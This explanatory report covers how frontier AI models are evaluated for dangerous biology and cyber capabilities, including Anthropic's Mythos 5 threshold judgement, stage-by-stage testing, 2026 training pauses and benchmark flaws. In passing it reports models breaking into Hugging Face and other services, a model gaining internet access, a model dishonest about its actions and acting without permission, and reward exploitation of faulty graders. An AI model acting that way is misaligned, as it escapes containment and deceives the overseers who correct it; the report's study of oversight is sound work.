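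Whether a 3 per cent success rate is dangerous depends on how many times an attacker can try. Someone who makes 100 attempts at that rate has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If testers see only failures, however many attempts they make, they can't rule out that the model would give an attacker a 95 per cent chance of success over the same number of attempts. Repeated attempts matter most in cyber security, where they often take little time or money and the attacker can usually see whether one has worked. A 3 per cent success rate is much less useful to an attacker if each attempt takes a year of laboratory work.

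The arithmetic also applies only to the conditions of the test. If a model fails a hundred times with poor instructions, that puts an upper limit on its success rate with those instructions, but better elicitation could raise the rate by any amount. A finding that a model is below a threshold is a claim that it can't do something, so all such findings have these problems.

### The judgement on Mythos 5

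In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cyber security. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and was available only to vetted partners. Anthropic treated the model as having crossed CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons. It reached two conclusions about CB-2, the threshold for help with new weapons, that seem hard to reconcile: without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it does not cross the threshold.

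The two conclusions are compatible because CB-2 requires a model to substitute for scarce, world-leading expertise, and a model can help a team a great deal without doing that. This wording was fairly new. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy since February. A Russian news article, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), reports that the threshold had previously covered models that "significantly help" threat actors. If so, Mythos 5, as Anthropic describes it, comes very close to meeting the old threshold. There is a good case for the new wording, because almost any model useful in biology might count as significant help under the old one. But relaxing a threshold as a company's models approach it invites suspicion, even if the new version is better.

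The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 came from an exercise that used a harmless task as a stand-in for weapons work. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered strain of a fungus that attacks rice. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

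Six teams is a small sample. If specialist knowledge made no difference at all, two or more generalist teams would beat every specialist team by luck one time in five. The result doesn't show that generalists are better, but it would be a surprising result if the specialists had kept a large advantage. All the teams used the model, so the exercise did not measure the gap between specialists and generalists without it.

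Anthropic also cited expert red-teamers who called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated. Several said it did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. On an automated test, the model predicted which altered virus shells would assemble correctly, and it still did well when given misleading training data that made other models perform worse.

Anthropic weighed two weaknesses against this. The model was good at recombining and extending published work but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgement, carrying out plans after identifying flaws in them and underestimating how errors accumulate over a long project. In a trial in which five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological attack, every plan had critical gaps. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because by the arithmetic above, no successes among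 five independent teams is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 45 per cent.

Some of Anthropic's other reasons are less convincing. The company points out that it can't test the model's designs in a laboratory. An untested design may work or fail, so this is a reason for uncertainty and hardly evidence that the model falls short. Anthropic also argues that people need a lot of scientific skill and experience with language models to get the best from Mythos 5. That would matter a great deal for a novice, but CB-2 is about well-funded teams with scientific training, who could hire someone with the missing experience.

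The process relies on expert judgement at nearly every stage. Experts choose which skills to test and grade the plans, and in some exercises the people who helped to produce a plan also rated its feasibility. Their ratings are coarse. On the scale that Anthropic published with its assessment of the later Mythos 5.1 model, experts score uplift from 0, for nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. A score of 3 is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Differences in tasks, skill in using the model or standards could explain a disagreement that wide, but the cause can't be identified from the average score.

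People weigh the results without a formula. At Anthropic, specialists write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what it means for the company's risk assessment. For Mythos 5, the decision depended partly on how widely the model had to be able to replace experts to meet the threshold. Anthropic thought that it might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas but not in most. The threshold doesn't specify how many areas are enough, and an attacker may need help in only one.

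The finding is defensible, though Anthropic admitted that it was much less clear than for earlier models. The company also restricted Fable 5's help with advanced biology research, much as it would have if the model had crossed CB-2, so the finding mattered less in practice than it might seem. In September it decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold either. The specialist teams scored slightly higher in a similar exercise, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists'.

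### From capability to risk

Even a correct judgement about CB-2 would not establish how likely an attack is. The expected number of successful attacks a year is *N* × *a* × *s*, where *N* is the number of groups that could attempt one, *a* is the share of them that try in a given year, and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the earlier example of ten groups a year, *N* × *a* was given as a single number of attempts. Capability tests provide evidence about only part of *s*, because a real attacker must also obtain materials, find a place to work and avoid detection.

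Even with a good test result, the risk estimate can easily remain very uncertain because the other quantities are uncertain. Suppose there are between 100 and 1,000 capable groups, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of them try each year, and each attempt has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of success. The estimate ranges from one successful attack in 10,000 years to one in 10 years. Even if a perfect trial established that the chance of success was 5 per cent, the estimate would still range from one in 2,000 years to one in 20.

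For Mythos 5, Anthropic estimated that the risk from new weapons was "low, but higher than for any previous model". This estimate depended on a view about what governments want, which no test of a model can check. The company thought a highly capable state that made a determined effort could have a significant chance of getting at the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the model, but it did not believe such states were prioritising this.

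Even when a company catches suspicious users, it has little evidence of their intent. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of scientists who had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company treated the cases as evidence of what its models can do, but would not assert that the scientists intended harm. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, according to a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026). The biological cases involved neither Fable nor Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September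 2026* (2026), so they are at best indirect evidence of how people would use Mythos 5.

Safeguards can also fail without the company noticing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards on the systems contractors use to give feedback on its models. Anthropic found no clear malicious use, but any risk estimate from that time that assumed the filters were working would have been wrong, however good the capability tests were.

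People disagree about whether to estimate risk numerically. The Frontier Model Forum considers it fundamentally difficult to derive a numerical estimate of risk from even the most realistic simulation, and sees no consensus on how to do it. It describes some attempts, which combine measured uplift with estimates of the number of attackers, or use experts' and forecasters' judgements of how a demonstrated ability would change the probability of harm. Ziosi and colleagues cite other proposals that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation. The comparison with those industries is limited because engineers can count how often a valve fails, while attackers are few and change their plans when they meet an obstacle.

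Without numbers, developers fall back on words such as "low" and "very low", which are hard to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic has since set out its argument about misaligned models more formally, but *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, describes the treatment of weapons and automated research as less formalised. A numerical range with stated assumptions would be more useful than a word, even if it were as wide as the one above, because readers could see whether a disagreement was about the model's abilities, the number of attackers or the strength of the safeguards.

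## When in a model's life is it tested, and for what?

A judgement about a model's tier applies to one version of the model at one time. Training keeps changing the model, and users find new uses for it after release, so developers have to reassess it repeatedly. METR found that safety policies typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. The research stage includes both pre-training and reinforcement learning, which need different tests. Planning comes before both, when there is no model to test.

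### Planning and compute thresholds

During planning, the developer decides how large a model to train, on what data, and whether its own security is good enough to start training. The model doesn't exist yet, so staff can only test its predecessors and forecast from the results. If the current model falls just short of a biology threshold and the next one will use ten times the computing power, the developer should expect to cross the threshold and prepare safeguards in advance. These forecasts predict average scores better than they predict which new skills will appear.

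Planning is also the time to remove dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this filtering was effective and selective for protein models that anyone can download, but that its effects might not last if a user fine-tunes the model, which means training it further.

Regulators who want to act before a model exists can use few measures, one of which is the amount of computation planned for training. The EU AI Act places general-purpose models in its systemic-risk tier if their training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations such as a multiplication). A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10²⁶.

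A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), for every token (word fragment) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the European threshold.

A training-compute threshold works as a first screen because it is easy to apply and exempts most small developers. But it counts only the computation used in training, which doesn't fully determine a model's ability. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, roughly a third of the European threshold. Models of this kind reason at length before they answer, so part of their ability comes from computation at run time.

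A training threshold doesn't count the computation a model uses to answer questions after training. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the 100-billion-parameter model in the example above uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations on a thousand-token answer. If it works on the problem for ten million tokens, it uses 2 × 10¹⁸, or ten thousand times as many. It may well then solve a problem it failed before, but its training total is still 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

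Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget they will allow and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. This could work for a model that people use through the developer's service, but if people can download the model, they set the budget themselves. A training threshold is still a reasonable way to decide which models regulators should look at first, as long as nobody assumes that a model below it is safe.

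### Pre-training and leading indicators

During pre-training, the developer has to decide whether to continue as planned and whether the model now needs stronger protection against theft. Staff can test checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model, but this is difficult because a model after pre-training alone continues text and may not follow instructions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may not be informative before fine-tuning. A low score might mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or only that it hasn't learned to answer questions.

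One remedy is to fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint and test that. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, describes a plan to fine-tune models for dangerous capabilities and test them at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute includes gains from better algorithms as well as more hardware, so a training method that is twice as efficient counts as a doubling.

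The spacing of tests matters because abilities can appear quickly as compute increases. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It infers that a risky ability might emerge over a threefold increase or less. If a developer tested only at every fourfold increase, an ability that emerged over a threefold increase could appear entirely between two tests. If the developer tested at every doubling, at least one test would take place while the ability was emerging.

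Running full assessments on many checkpoints would be expensive, so developers use leading indicators, which are cheap, automatic tests that help staff spot an unexpected jump. Suppose the trend from earlier checkpoints predicts a score of 52 per cent on a 400-question biology test, and the latest checkpoint scores 61 per cent. The standard error, which measures how much chance affects the score, is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 400), or about 2.5 percentage points, so the result is more than three and a half standard errors above the forecast. If the forecast was sound, luck is a very unlikely explanation, and staff should find out what changed.

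The developer also has to choose how large a jump should raise an alarm. With 20 such tests on each of 10 checkpoints, there are 200 chances for a false alarm. An alarm set at two standard errors would go off four or five times by luck, on average. At three standard errors, the chance of even one false alarm is about one in four, but the developer would miss more of the smaller real jumps. No threshold will catch a dangerous skill that the tests don't cover.

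METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, also begins with preliminary, low-cost evaluations. At the frontier, an alarm should lead to one of the fuller assessments described earlier. A comparison with older models typically takes days, and a search for missing skills takes up to a couple of weeks. If a three-month pre-training run continues during a two-week assessment, the model completes about another sixth of its training in that time. The developer must therefore either pause training or leave enough margin for the model to improve during the assessment. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to provide this margin.

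### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. For a frontier model, the tasks often involve running code and using tools over many steps, so this is usually the first stage where the model acts on computer systems. The developer has to decide whether a run is safe to start and whether to stop it if something looks wrong.

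Checkpoints now follow instructions, so most automated capability tests work. Staff can also study how the model behaves during training, for example how often it earns a reward by exploiting a faulty grader instead of doing the task. But good behaviour at one checkpoint is only limited evidence about the next, because training is still changing the model.

OpenAI accepts that it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment at this stage, so it depends more on containment and monitoring. Since the Hugging Face incident, it has come to believe that frontier models should train without live internet access. In August, OpenAI also said that when its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false and are expected to pause the work if they can't. Like precautionary placement, this rule favours caution when there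 is doubt.

Much of the work on safety cases has focused on deployment, a focus that Feakins and colleagues criticize, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applied them to development decisions, including training and fine-tuning. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star".

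The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to remove training tasks that reward cheating, use checkpoints to attack their own containment, and keep records that an agent can't alter. Developers would also track whether the model recognises tests, and set a level of recognition that blocks further work. Much of this evidence is about the developer's systems, so staff can gather some of it before a run begins, when there is little to learn from the model.

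The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI also admits that it will be hard to make these safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. Even so, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, by November the company already required an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent.

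Outsiders are also starting to see models at this stage. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi reports that METR will examine checkpoints and training records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR will look for misaligned behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed, but the agreement doesn't make the run conditional on METR's findings.

### Internal deployment

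The developer next decides which employees may use the model and what it may access. This access can grow considerably. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI's staff can connect internal models to more of the internet, to Slack, and to the company's code and infrastructure. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns of theft, harmful actions by the model itself, and misuse by insiders before public release.

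The model is now close to its final form, so full capability and behaviour tests are feasible. Employees' everyday work with the model also provides evidence. For example, Anthropic counted Mythos 5's errors in a sample of its staff's tasks. Such records show how a model behaves on long, messy projects that nobody designed as a test. They provide much less evidence about misuse, because there are few employees and most want the work to go well.

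The rules for this stage are patchy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal deployment only in some cases, and only for risks from models getting around oversight. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, but staff can use it for safety and security work immediately. The wait is long enough for a typical search for missing skills, but probably too short for a large trial with human participants. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work.

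### Release

Before release, the developer decides which outsiders, if any, may use the model and with what safeguards. Evaluators can test the finished model with and without its safeguards and, if they have time, run trials with people. When releases come weeks apart, a two-week assessment takes up much of the time between them.

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a model at this stage. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the planned GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. The new model was not always honest about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release but hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model. The tests kept a flawed model from the public, but OpenAI had already taken the risks of training it and trying it out.

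The Forum lists reversibility among the things that affect when a developer should test. A company can restrict or withdraw a model on its own servers, but it can't recall model files that people have downloaded, so it needs more confidence before publishing them.

### Use after release

After release, the developer has to decide whether its earlier judgement still holds. Even if the model's files haven't changed, users can connect it to new tools, write better instructions or let it work for longer. Caparelli Piochi notes that smaller models with extended reasoning can outperform models fourteen times larger at standard settings, and that an agent can call a model hundreds of times for a single task. Testing a model at one fixed budget therefore provides little information about such uses.

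*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (Zvi, 2023) argued that no test team can draw out a model's full abilities the way internet users will, and that developers should set their thresholds to allow for this. Millions of people try things that no small group of testers would think of. But any allowance for abilities discovered later is a guess, so developers also need to test again. They have good reason to do so whenever they update the model, give it new tools or raise its reasoning budget, and when test methods improve, since a model may have failed a task earlier only because the methods were poor.

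Monitoring can show developers what to investigate, for example if users have begun to automate work that the model couldn't do in the original tests. It is much less useful for a model that people run on their own computers. The developer can still repeat its tests on such a model and warn others about the results.

| Stage | Decision | Feasible tests | What they can miss | Safety tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
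| Planning | Whether to train, at what size and on what data | Tests of earlier models, forecasts, compute thresholds | New skills, gains from run-time computation | Data filtering, security upgrades |
| Pre-training | Whether to continue, how well to protect the model | Leading indicators, tests of fine-tuned checkpoints | Skills that the checkpoint can't yet show | Protection against theft, planned pauses |
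| Reinforcement learning | Whether to start, continue or resume a run | Capability and behaviour tests, review of training records | Later changes in behaviour | Isolation, monitoring, better rewards, safety cases |
| Internal deployment | Who may use the model, with what access | Full capability tests, study of everyday work | Misuse by outsiders | Access limits, monitoring, waiting periods |
| Release | Whether to release, to whom and how | Expert attacks, trials with people, safeguard tests | What many users will discover | Filters, limited access, safety cases |
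| Use | Whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the model | Repeat tests, analysis of misuse | Private use of downloaded models | Monitoring, updates, withdrawal of access |

### Why release is too late for the first test

A developer that tests a model only just before release spends months at risk of the model being stolen or causing damage, without knowing how dangerous it is. Late testing also makes a bad result harder to accept than it would have been halfway through training, because the developer has already paid for the training and customers are waiting.

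On 12 October 2026, AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks now emerge during development itself. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the post as guidance on gaps that appear during training and evaluation. Four days after the post, three US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in training and testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want companies to start or resume training runs, evaluations and deployments only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further and wants US law to require a risk assessment each time a company trains a model and before it uses the model internally, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*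 (2026).

### The pauses of 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its first such stop of 2026 in July, after its models broke into Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI halted work in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could safely resume.

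OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release had ended by 18 August, but a significant number of other tasks were still paused until security improved. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and in the meantime used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour.

The second stop came after a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September. IT之家 reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. According to The Insider, training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

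In August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On 30 November, however, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei explains that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

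The delay was still in effect in early December. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research was continuing, which would recover some of the lost time, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check when training begins. But the post also mentions, as supporting evidence, that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

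These decisions show that companies can stop before release, even under heavy competition. They are weaker evidence that routine tests catch problems in time. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed a break-out, although early test results on Astra also contributed to the first. Anthropic delayed its run because it was dissatisfied with its preparations, which it could judge without testing the new model.

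### What earlier gates cost

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute it monitors. Companies also run many small experiments for every large training run, and fully reviewing each one would take up time that specialists need for the dangerous ones.

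An early test can also mislead managers, who may relax when a half-trained model fails a biology test that it would pass a month later. So it makes little sense to demand the same evidence at every stage. Before a training run starts, a developer can show that its containment withstands attack and that someone has the authority to stop the run. It can leave the more expensive capability tests until the model has been trained enough for them to be informative, as long as it completes them before giving the model wider access.

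## What can standardised benchmarks show?

Benchmarks are among the cheapest capability tests to run, so developers can use them on every model and on many checkpoints. To build one for a risk domain, experts choose an ability that matters in a threat model, write tasks that require it and check each other's answers. They often ask human specialists to try the same tasks for comparison.

A benchmark's scoring rule can greatly affect its results. Many biology benchmarks use questions that list several statements, and give credit only for picking every correct statement and no others. Suppose a question has six statements and each is judged independently. A model that is right about each statement 90 per cent of the time gets 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, of such questions right. A person who is right about each statement 78 per cent of the time gets about 23 per cent, so a gap of 12 points in accuracy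 per statement becomes a gap of about 30 points in the benchmark score.

Scoring software can also misread answers. Reflection, a developer of open models, found that some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template, which made the software treat clear answers as missing. The company removed the sign before scoring, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Evaluators must also decide how to count refusals. SecureBio, a non-profit that builds many biology benchmarks, reports that GPT-5.4 refused about 16 per cent of the questions on its World-Class Biology test and got 57.2 per cent of the rest right. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 per cent and refused far fewer questions. If refusals count as wrong answers, GPT-5.4's score falls to about 48 per cent and GPT-5.5 scores higher. A useful report therefore gives the refusal rate, along with the model's settings, its tools and the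 number of attempts.

### Biology and chemistry

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark consists of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cyber security, on which random guessing scores 25 per cent. It excludes anything too sensitive to publish, so the questions cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous steps or necessary for them.

Grok 4.6 scored 90.0 per cent on the biology questions, slightly less than Grok 4.5, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a coding model from Meta, gives 86.4 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, a model from April 2025. Grok 4.6 therefore scored only about four points higher than Maverick after more than a year of progress, and the biology questions no longer distinguish between frontier models. The chemistry questions leave slightly more room for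 improvement: Grok 4.6 scored 85.3 per cent, while Reflection found scores between 58.6 and 78.2 per cent for 13 open models. Reflection's method did not let the models reason before they chose an answer, which may have lowered their scores.

LAB-Bench tests practical research skills, such as working with DNA sequences and correcting laboratory procedures. Each of its ProtocolQA questions is based on a published procedure with a serious mistake added. The model is given the failed result and must work out how to fix the procedure. OpenAI turned 108 of these multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones to make them harder and more realistic. In August 2025, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported that every model tested scored below 42 per cent, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. A year later, xAI reported 79.6 per cent for Grok 4.6 on an open-ended version. On LAB-Bench's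 practical multiple-choice questions, Grok 4.6 scored 80.7 per cent and Grok 4.5 scored 71.1, so the benchmark can still measure progress, though probably not for much longer.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) tests the ability to troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses, and many of its questions include images. It uses the strict scoring rule described above. When SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety launched it in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

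GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent on VCT in April 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54 per cent and outperformed every human expert tested, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. VCT scores still distinguish these models from those of 2025 but barely distinguish them from each other. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 56.4 per cent in Reflection's tests, which used a revised version of VCT without images.

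xAI reports a much higher VCT score, 67.4 per cent, for Grok 4.6. This may reflect greater ability, but xAI ran the test itself, and set-ups differ a lot. On a different set of 350 SecureBio virology questions, for example, OpenAI gave an average human score of 40 per cent, nearly twice the figure from VCT's launch.

### Cyber security

Capture-the-flag sets, whose tasks require a model to find a hidden flag, range from exercises in a single skill to long attacks. Reflection used 50 private challenges from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber abilities. Forty each test one skill, and the other ten require a whole attack, from exploring the target to acting inside it after the break-in. A model may issue up to 1,000 commands and gets no credit for partial success.

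AISI sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, compared with just over 10 per cent in early 2024. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete tasks requiring more than ten years' experience.

Some public cyber benchmarks no longer separate the best models well. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce crashes and write working attacks for known software flaws. xAI compares five models from three companies on it, and all score between 78.1 and 83.6 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench leaves no room for improvement. CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known flaws in web applications, has more room, since Grok 4.6 scored only 39.8 per cent.

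David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that by late 2025 his company considered public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated". Armadin sells AI-based security testing, which gives him an interest in making this claim, but the ExploitBench and CyberGym scores partly support it. Newer tests can still measure progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharp increase in ability on the company's FrontierCyber test. Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote a working attack on it.

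### METR's time horizon

A percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are. METR's time horizon instead expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the original method:

1. METR assembles tasks that a program can score. The first set had 170, mostly in software. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person 3 seconds. One of the longest is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes 8 hours.
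2. Skilled people attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. For 21 tasks without human attempts, researchers estimated the length.
3. Each model attempts each task about eight times. METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure, with a pass mark based on human performance if the task has a graded score.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the task's length, *t*:

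*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The fit gives the values of *h* and *β* that best match the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. The value of *β* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If *β* is 0.86, the formula gives o3 an 80 per cent chance on a 22-minute task and a 22 per cent chance on an 8-hour task. METR found a similar gap for models in general, whose 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons. A model with a horizon of 110 minutes may therefore fail at some tasks that take a person less than 110 minutes. It may also finish tasks much faster than a person, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model works.

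In May 2026, METR estimated the 50 per cent time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It also warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable, because only 5 of the 228 tasks in its current set are that long. If a model solves three of those five, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The estimated task length at which it succeeds half the time then depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and one unusually easy or difficult task can change the estimate substantially. The measure can still distinguish between models with shorter horizons, but it can't rank two models that are both above 16 hours. METR later gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust.

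METR could add longer tasks, but people would have to spend days or weeks on each one to establish its length. Longer tasks may not remove another limit. In July 2026, METR noted that some comparisons with people stop working once a model does at least as well as people at every level of spending, because there is then no level at which people overtake the model. METR suggests that evaluators could still compare the cost of reaching the same score with a person and with a model.

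### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when better models no longer get noticeably better scores, which can happen well below 100 per cent. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), which has 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses and similar pathogens, Reflection's five best open models scored between 60 and 61 per cent, a difference of one question. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the models have similar knowledge or whether the remaining questions are unusually hard or have disputed answers.

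Saturation matters most to a developer that relies on comparisons with older models. A new model may be much more dangerous than an older one that was safe to release, even if both get the same score on a saturated test. A top score is evidence that a model has the tested skill, but it doesn't show how far the model's ability exceeds what the test can measure.

Evaluators can make a test harder by limiting the model's resources. According to METR, AISI reported success rates so high in one set of tests that it could not calculate time horizons without a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Such a limit restores the differences between models' scores, but the scores then measure what a model can do within that limit.

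### Contamination and faulty tasks

Contamination occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or answers during training. Its score then partly measures memory. Faulty tasks also distort scores by rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones.

OpenAI found both problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. The model changes the code, and automatic tests check whether it has fixed the issue. The Frontier Model Forum lists the original SWE-bench among the tests that developers use to judge a model's autonomy.

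In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate may be lower among the problems OpenAI didn't audit, but those 82 alone make up about 16 per cent of the full set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The two faults make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

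A later OpenAI audit found that about 30 per cent of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, were broken. If so, about 512 tasks are sound and 219 are not. A reported score of 80.3 per cent amounts to 587 passes, so at least 75 of them must be on broken tasks. The model may have remembered those answers or guessed what a faulty test required, or the tests may have accepted bad work. Its score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72 per cent, if it passed every broken task, to 100 per cent, if it passed only 75 of them.

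Keeping tasks private reduces contamination. Participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study that used VCT and HPCT, had to agree not to share the questions. But outsiders can't check a private benchmark for faulty tasks. Evaluators can also write tasks about events too recent to be in the training data, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra on newer software flaws. Such a test soon goes out of date, because the next model may train on the same material.

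### Sampling error

Even a flawless benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. If a model gets 80 per cent of 200 questions right, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 5.5 points either way, so the model's success rate on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5 to 85.5 per cent. Halving the margin would require four times as many questions. The report on Meta's coding model gives margins for WMDP of about 2 points on the 1,273 biology questions and more than 4 points on the 408 chemistry questions.

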